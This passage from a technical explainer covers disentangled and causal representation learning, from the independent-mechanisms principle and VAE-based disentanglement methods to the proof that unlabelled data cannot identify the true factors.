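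The last step does not follow logically from the ICM principle. The principle rules out a change in one mechanism spreading to the others, but it allows an event that changes every mechanism at once, such as a change of climate that comes with a reorganised station network. The paper's introduction calls the hypothesis a consequence of the principle, but where the paper states the hypothesis, it claims only that the two are consistent. It also does not specify there how to measure whether a change is small.

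In the formulation of Schölkopf and colleagues, a change must affect only a few mechanisms, though it can alter many values. They give the example of a robot whose finger moves and makes a cube fall. The positions of both finger and cube change, but someone intervened only on the finger. The cube still follows the same rule, that it falls when nothing supports it. In the image, many pixels change at the same time, and a change in the lighting or the camera angle may alter all of them.

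A learner given data from before and after a change can therefore prefer codes in which few mechanisms differ. Researchers later proved that sparse changes are enough to recover the factors under suitable conditions.

### An encoder, a causal model and a decoder

In the weather example somebody has already measured altitude and temperature. With images, the learner has to find the variables as well as the mechanisms. Both papers propose an autoencoder with a causal model in the middle:

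1. An encoder q turns the image x into n noise values, U = (U_1, …, U_n).
2. The structural assignments f turn the noise values into causal variables, S_i := f_i(PA_i, U_i). They start with the variables that have no parents and work down the graph.
3. A decoder p turns the causal variables into an image.

Training makes p(f(q(x))) as close as possible to x. The encoder returns noise values rather than the causal variables because the noise values are the model's independent inputs, and the assignments calculate everything else from them.

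In the conveyor-belt example from the first section, a tile's position S_1 affects its apparent size S_2 because the belt runs towards the camera. With invented and simplified equations,

S_1 := U_1
S_2 := U_2 + 0.1 S_1

U_2 stands for the size of the tile itself.

| Change | U | Position, apparent size |
|---|---|---|
| none | (20, 6) | (20, 8) |
| push the tile along the belt | (40, 6) | (40, 10) |
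| swap in a larger tile | (20, 10) | (20, 12) |
| turn the camera so that the belt no longer approaches it (S_2 := U_2) | (20, 6) | (20, 6) |

Pushing the tile and swapping it each change one noise value. Turning the camera replaces the rule that connects position with apparent size, and leaves those noise values and the rest of the model unchanged.

If the causal graph is unknown, training can merge the assignments and the decoder into a single function, p(f(·)). Schölkopf and colleagues point out that this leaves an ordinary autoencoder, with the causal graph as an unspecified part of its decoder. Such a model could have one dimension for position and an independent one for tile size, which would fully satisfy the usual idea of disentanglement. A user could push the tile or swap it by editing one number. But no separate part of the model contains the rule for apparent size, so the user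 could not adapt the model to the new camera angle by replacing that rule alone. Requiring separately changeable mechanisms is therefore stricter than requiring one coordinate per independent factor.

A model can reconstruct images accurately without having this structure. The papers suggest making both the noise values and the mechanisms independent, for example by requiring that the mechanisms stay the same across problems or that few of them change after an action. Schölkopf also describes a check called *hybridisation*, which decodes a mix of noise values from two images and uses a second network to test whether the result looks like a valid image. This can expose some bad codes. Suppose the position and size of the white square from the first section each run from 0 to 10, and a code stores their sum and difference. Combining a sum of 20 from one image with a difference of 10 from another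 gives position 15, which never occurs in the data.

A network can also learn to separate mechanisms. Schölkopf reports an experiment by Parascandolo and others (2018) in which unknown operations shifted handwritten characters, inverted their contrast or added noise. Several modules each produced a restoration of a distorted character, and a discriminator, a network that scores how genuine an image looks, selected the best one. Only the winning module was then trained on that character. Over time each module specialised in undoing one operation, and the modules also worked on other data, including Sanskrit characters. Because the operations were separate by design, the experiment is evidence that competition between modules can find independent mechanisms where they exist, but it doesn't show that most data has them.

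### Forks and knives

If the causal graph has no edges, every PA_i is empty and the causal factorisation reduces to P(S_1) × … × P(S_n). The factors are then statistically independent, the special case that much disentanglement research assumes when looking for independent dimensions.

Schölkopf and colleagues object in a footnote that forks and knives tend to appear together, yet we might still want a code to treat them as separate things. Suppose that of 100 photographs of tables, 45 show both, 45 show neither, 5 show only a fork and 5 only a knife. The two dimensions of the code (fork, knife) are then strongly dependent. A code that instead records whether there is a fork and whether exactly one of the two items is missing has independent dimensions. Half of the photographs show a fork, a tenth have exactly one item missing, and 5 in 100 have both properties, which is a half times a tenth.

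A method that rewards independence therefore favors the second code. But if a user changes its first number from "fork" to "no fork" and leaves the other alone, the knife disappears too. In a real kitchen, a person can take away the fork and leave the knife. The ICM principle is consistent with this, because it requires the mechanisms to be independent but allows the variables to depend on one another.

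### A score for interventional robustness

The fork does not cause the knife to appear. Both are there because someone laid the table. Suter and colleagues built their definition of disentanglement around this kind of dependence. In a *disentangled causal process*, confounders C may affect the factors z_i, and the factors produce the image x:

C := N_C
z_i := f_i(PA_i, N_i), where PA_i contains only confounders
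x := g(z, N_x)

All the noise terms N are independent. Any correlation between factors therefore disappears once the confounders are known, and intervening on one factor does not change the distribution of the others.

The definition applies to the generative process, not to the learned representation. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) defines disentanglement separately for each. Variables are disentangled if intervening on some of them does not affect the rest. A representation is disentangled with respect to those variables if, for each of its dimensions, there is one variable such that interventions on the others do not change the dimension while that variable is held fixed.

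Suter and colleagues' *interventional robustness score* (IRS) measures how far a code meets this second requirement. Let L be a set of latent dimensions, I the factors they should follow, and J the factors they should ignore. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Hold the factors in I at some values by intervention, and find the average code in L.
2. Also set the factors in J, choosing the values that move the average code as far as possible from the one in step 1. Record the distance.
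3. Average this worst-case distance over the values of the factors in I, weighted by how often they occur. The result is EMPIDA(L | I, J), the expected maximal post-interventional disagreement.
4. Divide by the largest distance that occurs when no factor is held fixed and all d factors can vary:

IRS(L | I, J) = 1 − EMPIDA(L | I, J) / EMPIDA(L | ∅, {1, …, d})

The score of a single dimension is the highest IRS obtained by taking each factor in turn as I and all the others as J. A score of 1 means that only one factor can change the dimension.

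Unlike scores based on mutual information, this score emphasizes the worst case. Suppose the position and size of the square are independent, and each is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 10. One dimension equals the position, plus 5 when the size is 10, which happens in one image out of eleven.

| Dimension | Modularity | IRS |
|---|---|---|
| position | 1 | 1 |
| position, plus 5 if the size is 10 | 0.996 | 0.52 |
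| position + size | 0 | 0.50 |

The rare jump barely changes Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score, but it halves the IRS. The IRS, however, is poor at distinguishing this nearly clean dimension from one that mixes both factors completely. Its scale also needs careful interpretation, because a dimension that sums d factors of equal range scores 1/d rather than 0.

Suter and colleagues calculate the IRS from labelled data without performing any interventions. If certain shapes are usually red, the procedure gives less weight to the common combinations, which removes the effect of the confounding. The computing time grows linearly with the number of images. However, reweighting cannot replace missing combinations of factor values, so the data must contain all the relevant ones, and their number grows exponentially with the number of factors.

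They tested a variational autoencoder (VAE), which is a probabilistic autoencoder, and four variants designed to separate factors. Each model learned ten dimensions from images that varied in shape, scale, orientation, and horizontal and vertical position.

| Model | IRS | Modularity | DCI disentanglement | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| Annealed β-VAE | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.79 |
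| DIP-VAE | 0.43 | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.82 |
| FactorVAE | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.16 | 0.74 |

The β-TCVAE is the most robust model but scores worst on DCI disentanglement and informativeness. Suter and colleagues attribute the low DCI value partly to the model's few active dimensions and partly to its designers' choice to ignore shape when tuning it. They ran each method with its published settings, so the table is more useful for comparing the scores than for ranking the methods.

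Across all 50 dimensions, the IRS and the mutual information score tended to rise together, with some clear exceptions. For example, one dimension of the DIP-VAE followed the scale of the object almost linearly. It ranked in the top 18 per cent by DCI-style importance and the top 33 per cent by mutual information, but in the bottom 4 per cent by IRS, because changes in position or orientation could still shift it considerably. Using this dimension to measure size would give wrong values for some positions.

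Reddy, Godfrey L and Balasubramanian (2021), in *On Causally Disentangled Representations*, criticise the score on two counts. They found that a model can reach a good IRS after very little training, while its reconstructions are still bad. This is unsurprising, since a dimension can be perfectly robust in a code that has lost most of the factors. They also note that a single dimension can encode two highly correlated factors without the score separating them. Their alternative, *unconfoundedness*, finds the set of dimensions that belongs to each factor and measures the overlap between every pair of sets:

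overlap = (number of dimensions in both sets) / (number in either set)

The unconfoundedness score is 1 minus the average overlap, so a code that stores fork and knife in one shared dimension gets 0. A companion score, computed with the decoder, measures whether, for example, changing the background dimensions leaves the ball in front unaltered. Reddy and colleagues still use the IRS to decide which dimensions belong to which factor, so unconfoundedness does not fully replace it.

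Both groups assume that factors do not affect one another, so their accounts are narrower than that of Schölkopf and colleagues. Position and apparent size on the conveyor belt violate this assumption, as do altitude and temperature. Suter and colleagues also rely on the assumption when they estimate the effect of setting one factor. They average over the other factors as they occur in the data, which is valid only if setting the first factor does not change the others. Moving a tile along the belt also changes its apparent size, so the average would include combinations of position and size that the intervention does not produce.

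### What fixes the variables

The formulation so far covers how to use the right variables but not how to choose them. The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis helps with that choice only relative to a particular set of changes. Suppose a machine has two controls for the white square. One moves it to the right and enlarges it by the same amount, and the other moves it to the right and shrinks it by the same amount. The first control changes the sum of position and size but not their difference, and the second does the reverse. If all changes come from these controls, then the sum and difference are the variables that can change separately, and the code described as entangled in the first section is the one with sparse changes.

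Granularity raises the same difficulty. If people always move the fork and knife together, one variable for "cutlery" describes every change. Two variables become necessary when somebody takes only the knife. Schölkopf and colleagues write that the available shifts, interventions and other supervision determine which variables a learner can extract and how fine-grained they are. They add that whether to treat an object as one entity or as a composition of parts depends on the task.

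The claim that changes are sparse in the right variables is circular if the right variables are defined as those in which changes are sparse. It becomes a real claim when one set of variables keeps the changes sparse across many situations, including some that were not used to choose the variables. The same test applies to the ICM principle when nobody knows the variables in advance, as with the features inside a language model.

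Some variables do not support well-defined interventions. Average annual temperature, for example, summarizes 365 days. Someone could raise it by one degree through hotter summers or milder winters, which would affect a fruit harvest differently. The intervention "set the average to 10 degrees" therefore has no single effect on the harvest. Schölkopf and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to state general conditions under which such summaries work as causal variables. In the 2019 paper, Schölkopf says more bluntly that one can derive a simple causal model from the underlying physics only if suitable high-level variables exist, which he calls "probably the exception rather than the rule".

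Marconato and colleagues instead judge a representation by whether the person using it can understand it. A doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial" to follow an explanation, but the word is gibberish to the patient. In their view, a disentangled representation can still be uninterpretable if its variables do not match the user's concepts, which may themselves influence one another. This criterion settles which variables to use for a given user, but it means giving up the hope that the data or the world will settle the choice for everyone.

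In their 2021 paper, Schölkopf and colleagues also consider why researchers should not just train a huge model on data that includes all possible interventions. They grant that bigger models and data sets often do better on tests with shifted data, at least in the short term. They reply that nobody can verify in advance that the data is diverse enough, and that a learner that ignores a valid assumption should do worse than one that uses it. The second argument holds only if the assumption is valid and the learner can exploit it. Schölkopf and colleagues concede that there is no consensus on which aspects of data reveal causal relations and that scalable algorithms are often lacking. They leave it to future research to provide compelling evidence that causal representations transfer better than statistical ones on real-world problems.

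## Training an autoencoder towards independent dimensions

Between 2016 and 2019, most researchers who wanted to separate factors without labels tried to make the latent dimensions statistically independent. They did this by changing the training objective of the *variational autoencoder* (VAE).

### The variational autoencoder

Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced the VAE in 2013. An ordinary autoencoder turns an image x into a single code c. The encoder of a VAE instead produces a mean μ_j and a standard deviation σ_j for each latent dimension j, and the code is a random draw:

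c_j = μ_j + σ_j ε_j

Here ε_j is noise from a standard Gaussian distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. Write q(c|x) for the resulting distribution of codes for the image x, and p(x|c) for the probability that the decoder assigns to x when it receives the code c. Training maximises the average over all images of

E_q(c|x)[log p(x|c)] − KL(q(c|x) ‖ p(c))

The first term measures reconstruction. It is high if the decoder finds the original image probable given the noisy code, and in practice it is often just the squared pixel error with a minus sign. The second term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only if they are identical. It compares the encoder's distribution with a fixed *prior* p(c), in which every dimension is an independent standard Gaussian. Such a prior is *factorised*, meaning that its density is a product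 with one term for each dimension. For Gaussians, the KL term has a simple formula:

KL = ½ Σ_j (μ_j² + σ_j² − ln σ_j² − 1)

A dimension with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every image adds nothing to the KL term, but it carries no information about the image. A dimension that encodes an image with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1 adds about 3.8 nats. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) therefore treats the dimensions as noisy communication channels and the average KL term as an upper limit on the information they transmit.

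### A heavier weight on the KL term

In 2016 Irina Higgins and others at DeepMind proposed the *β-VAE*, which multiplies the KL term by a number β:

E_q(c|x)[log p(x|c)] − β KL(q(c|x) ‖ p(c))

With β = 1, the β-VAE is the ordinary VAE. The published experiments used values of β from 4 to 250, depending on the data set, according to *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations* (Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan, 2017).

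An encoder can lower the KL term only by moving the means towards zero or by adding noise. Both make the codes of different images overlap, so the decoder sometimes reconstructs the wrong image. The resulting error is smallest when the overlapping codes belong to similar images, so training moves similar images close together in the code. Burgess and colleagues showed this with pictures of a blurred dot that varied only in its horizontal and vertical position. An ordinary VAE spread the two factors over four dimensions, and a small step in its code sometimes made the dot jump. A β-VAE with β = 150 used two dimensions, and the dot moved smoothly.

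The drawback is worse reconstruction, because a code with less information cannot describe every detail. Burgess and colleagues examined which details survive, using dSprites, a standard set of images of white shapes on a black background. They gave a model the true factors, let it learn how much noise to add to each, and slowly raised the permitted KL from 0.5 to 25 nats. At 3.1 nats the reconstructions showed only where the shape was. Scale had appeared by 7.3 nats, the type of shape by 15.4 and rotation by 23.8. Position comes first because misplacing the shape by a few pixels ruins the pixel-by-pixel match. The experiment shows which factors are most worth encoding, but not whether a model could discover them, since this one was given the true factors.

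The same group turned this into a training method, which later papers call AnnealedVAE. It penalises the distance between the KL term and a target that rises during training, so the model can add one factor at a time and still reconstruct well at the end. But someone has to choose the schedule, and *Closed-Loop Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement with β-VAE Distillation and Diffusion Probabilistic Feedback* (2024) argues that a hand-made schedule is hard to control across data sets.

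### Three parts of the penalty

The β-VAE penalises useful information along with dependence between dimensions. To separate the two, let q(c) be the distribution of codes over the whole data set, that is, the average of q(c|x) over all images. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, proved that the average KL term is a sum of three parts:

average KL = I(x; c) + KL(q(c) ‖ Π_j q(c_j)) + Σ_j KL(q(c_j) ‖ p(c_j))

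- I(x; c) is the mutual information between image and code. Lowering it damages the reconstruction.
- The middle part is the *total correlation*, which measures how far the dimensions are from independence. Despite its name, it also registers dependence that an ordinary correlation misses.
- The last part measures how far each dimension, taken alone, is from its prior.

If a code's two dimensions are jointly Gaussian with correlation ρ, its total correlation is −½ ln(1 − ρ²). This is about 0.51 nats for ρ = 0.8 and zero for ρ = 0.

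We can complete the example by assuming that each dimension has variance 1 over the whole data set, of which 0.1 is encoder noise.

| | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 1.79 | 2.30 |
| Total correlation | 0.51 | 0 |
| Distance of single dimensions from the prior | 0 | 0 |
| Average KL | 2.30 | 2.30 |

The average KL is the same for both codes, as it is whenever each dimension has the same mean, variance and noise level in both, because the encoder's noise and the prior treat each dimension separately. Raising β therefore penalises correlation only indirectly. It increases the penalty on the KL, and the independent code transmits more information for the same KL. Chen and colleagues attribute the success of the β-VAE to the total correlation term, but this example suggests that the term acts indirectly.

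### Penalising only the dependence

Kim and Mnih (2018) proposed *FactorVAE* in *Disentangling by Factorising*, and Chen and colleagues independently proposed *β-TCVAE*. Both methods increase the weight on total correlation alone, and their objectives are equivalent. Kumar and colleagues' *DIP-VAE* uses the covariance instead of total correlation. The next table gives the penalty that each method subtracts from the reconstruction term, where I, TC and D are the three parts of the KL term. The last two columns apply each penalty to the example with β = 4, γ = 3 and λ = 1.

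| Method | Penalty | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | I + TC + D | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| β-VAE | β (I + TC + D) | 9.21 | 9.21 |
| FactorVAE | I + (1 + γ) TC + D | 3.84 | 2.30 |
| β-TCVAE | I + β TC + D | 3.84 | 2.30 |
| DIP-VAE-II | I + TC + D + λ (squared distance of the covariance from the identity matrix) | 3.58 | 2.30 |

Total correlation is hard to calculate in practice, because q(c) is an average over every image in the data set. FactorVAE estimates it with a second network, in four steps:

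1. Draw a batch of codes, one row per image.
2. Shuffle each column separately. Every dimension keeps its own distribution but loses its connection to the others.
3. Train a discriminator D to estimate the probability that a code is an original and not a shuffled one.
4. Estimate the total correlation as the average of log[D(c)/(1 − D(c))] over the original codes.

If the discriminator cannot distinguish the two kinds of sample, the estimated total correlation is zero. Kim and Mnih found that the estimates were consistently too low, although the true total correlation still fell during training.

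The β-TCVAE needs no second network. For a data set of N images and a batch of M, it approximates the density of a code by

q(c) ≈ (1/NM) Σ_m q(c|x_m)

where the sum runs over the images in the batch, including the one that produced c. This estimate is biased too, but it is cheaper.

Both methods lost less reconstruction quality than the β-VAE. On dSprites, FactorVAE reached a mean disentanglement score of about 0.82, compared with about 0.73 for the β-VAE at the same reconstruction error. Kim and Mnih introduced this score because a β-VAE that ignored orientation had scored perfectly on an older metric. Their models found position and scale more reliably than orientation and shape. On a set of three-dimensional scenes, FactorVAE and the β-VAE had similar best scores, and FactorVAE had a slightly lower reconstruction error (3515 against 3570).

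Chen and colleagues compared models trained on pictures of chairs. Judging by eye, they found that both the β-VAE and the β-TCVAE learned dimensions for viewing angle, size, leg style and backrest, and that the β-TCVAE also learned dimensions for the chair's material and the rotation of swivel legs. In their other tests, many β-TCVAE runs scored poorly, although the best half did well, and with fully connected networks FactorVAE did worse on dSprites than the β-VAE.

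A low total correlation also doesn't guarantee a good code. If every dimension but one is pure noise, the total correlation is zero, as Kim and Mnih point out, but the code has lost most of the factors.

DIP-VAE avoids estimating total correlation. The covariance of the codes has two sources:

Cov(c) = average encoder noise + Cov(μ(x))

The noise contributes only to the diagonal of Cov(c), so any covariance between dimensions comes from the means. DIP-VAE-I pushes the off-diagonal entries of Cov(μ(x)) towards 0 and the diagonal entries towards 1. Without the second penalty, the model could reduce the covariances by shrinking all the means. DIP-VAE-II applies the same two penalties to Cov(c). Kumar and colleagues report better disentanglement than with the β-VAE and images as good as those of an ordinary VAE. They warn that DIP-VAE-I keeps every dimension active, which may split a factor across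 several dimensions when the code has more dimensions than the data has factors. DIP-VAE-II allows spare dimensions to fill with noise.

Matching the covariance also misses some dependence. If position and size are independent and uniform over equal ranges, their sum and difference have zero covariance but are still dependent, with a total correlation of about 0.31 nats. The penalty therefore does not rule out a code that uses the sum and difference as its dimensions.

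Most of these methods also make the dimensions independent in random draws from the encoder, but users normally take the means μ(x) as the representation. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) compared six methods across more than 12,000 models and found that stronger penalties generally lowered the total correlation of the draws but raised that of the means. DIP-VAE-I was the exception, as it acts on the means directly. Noise can explain such a gap. If two dimensions have perfectly correlated means with a variance of only 0.01, and the encoder adds independent noise of variance 0.99 to each, the correlation between the draws is 0.01 and the penalty is almost zero.

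### Why factors line up with single dimensions

Independence alone does not explain why these models often give a factor its own dimension. As described in the first section, the sum and difference of two independent Gaussian factors with equal variance are also independent. They are the original code rotated by 45 degrees, apart from scale and sign, so a penalty on total correlation is the same for both codes.

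*Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) traces the alignment to a simplification in the encoder. VAEs usually give each latent dimension its own separate Gaussian noise (a *diagonal* covariance matrix) because this is easier to compute than noise that is correlated across dimensions. With correlated noise, the encoder could rotate the code and its noise together without changing the objective, but separate noise prevents this.

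Rolínek and colleagues illustrate the effect with a decoder that turns two latent numbers into three outputs:

(c₁, c₂) → (4c₁ + c₂, −3c₁ + c₂, 5c₁ − c₂)

Noise in the code causes an expected squared error of

50σ₁² + 3σ₂²

because 4² + 3² + 5² = 50 and 1² + 1² + 1² = 3. The first dimension affects the output much more, so it should have less noise. Making either dimension more precise raises the KL term, which depends on the product σ₁σ₂. If we hold this product at 1, the smallest possible error is 2√(50 × 3), or about 24.5.

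Without noise, rotating the code by 45 degrees and adjusting the decoder to match leaves the outputs unchanged. With noise, the error becomes 30.5σ₁² + 22.5σ₂², and its minimum is 52.4. Both dimensions now affect the output strongly, so putting most of the noise in either one would cause a large error. The training objective therefore favors the original axes.

The minimum is lowest when changes in the two dimensions alter the output in perpendicular directions. For this decoder, the best rotation gives about 23.2. Rolínek and colleagues prove a corresponding result for nonlinear decoders. Their proof covers small changes around each image and relies on simplifying assumptions that held during most of the training in their experiments. *Principal component analysis* (PCA), a classical method that finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance, determines its axes in much the same way.

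Their experiments support the explanation, because allowing correlated noise removed the advantage. The scores below are from a version of the mutual information gap.

| Model | dSprites | Square plane embedded linearly in three dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE, separate noise | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| β-VAE, correlated noise | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.09 | 0.71 |

The mechanism depends only on how the factors change the pixels. It recovers the true factors if they alter the image in perpendicular directions and with different strengths. When two factors have equal strength, such as the horizontal and vertical position of a round dot, every rotation of the two latent axes is locally as good as any other.

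### When the true factors are correlated

If the factors depend on one another, like the fork and knife in the previous section, penalizing dependence between latent dimensions can favour an entangled code. For example, if position and size are Gaussian with equal variance and correlation 0.8, a code that stores each in its own dimension has a total correlation of 0.51 nats, while a code that stores their sum and difference has a total correlation of zero.

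Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, similarly prove that no model with a factorised prior can match the data perfectly if it gives correlated factors their own independent dimensions. For example, foot length and body height are correlated, so a model that gives each its own independent dimension will generate tall people with tiny feet far more often than they occur in the data. A model with one dimension for overall size and another for the deviation from the usual proportions may be able to match the data perfectly.

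To test how much this matters in practice, Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models on three image data sets. In each data set they chose one pair of factors and sampled the images so that the pair's values lay close to a straight line, with a spread σ of 0.2, 0.4 or 0.7 of the factors' range. The other factors varied independently. For 2,880 of the models they used the β-VAE, AnnealedVAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and both versions of DIP-VAE, each with six penalty strengths and five random starting points. The table gives their measure of how hard two factors are to separate in the code (lower is better).

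| Data set and correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: object size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Median of the other pairs | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| dSprites: orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Median of the other pairs | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D: two movements of a robot arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
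| Median of the other pairs | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Strong correlation raised the measure in all three data sets, but the effect was large only in Shapes3D. There, as expected from the sum-and-difference example, one dimension typically followed the line along which size and angle rise together, and another followed the direction across it.

Chen and colleagues had earlier reported that the β-TCVAE could still separate two correlated factors in pictures of faces, though less often than when the factors were independent. The correlation they tested was much weaker than the strongest one tested by Träuble and colleagues, in which some combinations of factors practically never occurred. In Chen and colleagues' data, the most common combination was only four times as likely as the rarest.

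The entangled models still encoded the factors. Träuble and colleagues found that one Shapes3D model could reconstruct combinations of size and angle absent from its training data. Its codes formed a regular but tilted grid in the plane of the two mixed dimensions, so a few labels are enough to straighten it. They identified the two dimensions, fitted a linear regression from them to the true size and angle, and replaced them with the regression's predictions. With 100 labelled images, the measure fell from 0.38 to 0.17 for σ = 0.2 and from 0.26 to 0.10 for σ = 0.4. Using 10,000 labels lowered the first figure only slightly further, to 0.15.

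The linear correction fails if the mixture spreads over more than two dimensions, or if a factor has no natural order, such as colour. A nonlinear correction can then help. The remaining 1,380 models learned without labels from pairs of images that differed in one factor, and they often reached a perfect DCI disentanglement score even when factors were strongly correlated.

### Later versions

Some later methods keep these penalties but change the code or the decoder. Kim and Mnih had suspected that their models struggled with shape partly because the latent dimensions were Gaussian, whereas shape takes discrete values such as square or heart. In *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024), each latent dimension instead takes one of K discrete values, and a discriminator estimates the total correlation as in FactorVAE. *Closed-Loop Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement*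 combines a β-VAE with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. Because a diffusion model adds information gradually, it can replace AnnealedVAE's hand-designed schedule.

*Disentangling Granularity* (2025) starts from the β-TCVAE and repeatedly splits its total correlation term into smaller parts. It leaves the mutual information term unchanged because researchers still disagree on whether penalising it helps.

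*A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) treats the KL penalty as one of several generic constraints on a code, alongside sparsity and discrete codes. It contrasts these with causal constraints, which require, for example, that part of the code stay the same between two related observations. Causal constraints can also be used with training tasks other than reconstruction, such as predicting the hidden part of an image. In the paper's experiments, how well they worked depended strongly on the training task.

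## Why unlabelled data cannot settle which factors are found

The methods in the previous section reward codes whose dimensions are independent. In 2019 Locatello and colleagues proved that independence cannot identify the true factors, because infinitely many entangled codes have equally independent dimensions. The same paper reported an experiment on more than 12,000 trained models, which they enlarged the following year.

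### Two models of the same images

The theorem applies to two or more continuous factors z = (z₁, …, z_d) that are independent of one another. For any such factors, there are infinitely many invertible functions f, from the set of possible factor values to itself, with two properties:

- f(z) has the same distribution as z, that is, P(f(z) ≤ u) = P(z ≤ u) for every u.
- Every output depends on every factor, that is, ∂f_i/∂z_j ≠ 0 for all i and j at almost every point.

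Suppose the images come from x = g(z), where g is the mixing function. A rival model uses the factors ẑ = f(z) and the mixing function g(f⁻¹(ẑ)), which undoes f and then applies g. Because ẑ has the same distribution as z, both models produce every image with the same probability. An encoder that recovers z is disentangled if the first model is true and entangled if the rival is. A learner that has only images cannot determine which model is true, however many images it has.

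The theorem requires continuous factors, but discrete factors have the same problem. If a square has 10 equally likely positions and 10 equally likely sizes, any reshuffling of the 100 combinations preserves their distribution.

### Rotating Gaussian factors

The simplest case has two independent factors that both follow a standard Gaussian distribution. Let f rotate each pair of values by 45 degrees around the origin:

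f(z₁, z₂) = ((z₁ − z₂)/√2, (z₁ + z₂)/√2)

This turns (1, 0) into about (0.71, 0.71) and (2, 0) into about (1.41, 1.41), so changing only the first factor changes both outputs. Apart from scale, the outputs are the difference and the sum of the factors, which is the entangled code from the first section.

The rotation does not change the distribution, because the density of the pair is

p(z₁, z₂) = exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2) / 2π

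which depends only on the distance from the origin. The point (1, 0) is at distance 1, and so is (0.71, 0.71). The rotated pairs are therefore spread exactly like the original ones, and a decoder that rotates them back before drawing produces the same images equally often. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) gives the general version, in which any orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) can replace the 45-degree turn. VAEs normally use a standard Gaussian prior, so the distribution of their latents does nothing to exclude such rotations.

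### The proof for other distributions

In linear independent component analysis (ICA), non-Gaussian factors remove this ambiguity. They don't help when the mixing may be nonlinear, because a separate function for each factor can give it any distribution, including a Gaussian one, as *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) points out. Locatello and colleagues use this in their proof, which constructs f in five steps:

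1. Replace each factor by F_i(z_i), the probability that this factor is no larger than z_i. The results are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Apply Φ⁻¹ to each number, where Φ is the same kind of function for a standard Gaussian. The results are independent standard Gaussians.
3. Multiply them by an orthogonal matrix A that has no zero entries. They remain independent standard Gaussians.
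4. Apply Φ to each number, which makes it uniform again.
5. Apply F_i⁻¹ to each number, which gives it the distribution of the original factor.

Written as one formula,

f(z) = F⁻¹(Φ(A Φ⁻¹(F(z))))

Only the third step mixes the factors, since the others treat each number separately. Because A has no zero entries, each output depends on every factor. With two factors, A can be any rotation whose angle is not a multiple of 90 degrees. For more factors, the proof uses reflections of the form A = I − 2vvᵀ, where v is a vector of length 1. Suitable choices of v give infinitely many matrices with no zero entries.

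The table shows the five steps for two images of the white square. Position and size are independent here, and each is uniformly distributed between 0 and 10.

| | First square | Second square |
|---|---|---|
| Position, size | (8.41, 5) | (9.77, 5) |
| 1. Uniform between 0 and 1 | (0.841, 0.5) | (0.977, 0.5) |
| 2. Gaussian | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 3. Rotated by 45 degrees | (0.71, 0.71) | (1.41, 1.41) |
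| 4. Uniform between 0 and 1 | (0.760, 0.760) | (0.921, 0.921) |
| 5. Original range | (7.60, 7.60) | (9.21, 9.21) |

The squares differ only in position, yet both numbers in the new code change. Requiring independent latents rules out the plain sum and difference of two uniform factors, since these are dependent. This curved version still meets the requirement because its two numbers, like position and size, are independent and uniform between 0 and 10.

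### Earlier results in nonlinear ICA

Specialists in ICA already knew about this ambiguity. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, had shown that infinitely many solutions always exist if nothing restricts the mixing function, and had constructed families of them. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) traces the argument back to a construction Georges Darmois published in 1952. It describes the 1999 result as a slight generalisation of that construction and the 2019 theorem as a slight variation on it.

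Darmois's construction works on any two observed variables, such as people's height and weight. One can keep height and replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height. These percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every height, so they are independent of height. One could also keep weight and use the percentile of height among people of the same weight, or start from a combination of the two, such as body mass index. Each choice gives a pair of independent components, and nothing in the data identifies one pair as the true one.

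Locatello and colleagues cite Hyvärinen and Pajunen and say that the theorem may not surprise readers familiar with the ICA and causality literature. They describe their new contribution as an explicit construction of two sets of latents that are completely entangled with each other. It perhaps mattered more because of the people it reached than because of its mathematics, since many methods in use at the time ignored the problem.

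The theorem assumes independent factors, and Locatello and colleagues only conjectured that it extends to dependent ones. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) notes that Darmois's construction gives independent components even if the true factors were dependent. It concludes that no fixed prior is enough, whether or not the prior is a product of separate terms. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) attributes the failure of earlier models to priors that do not depend on another observed variable, such as a class label or the time of an observation.

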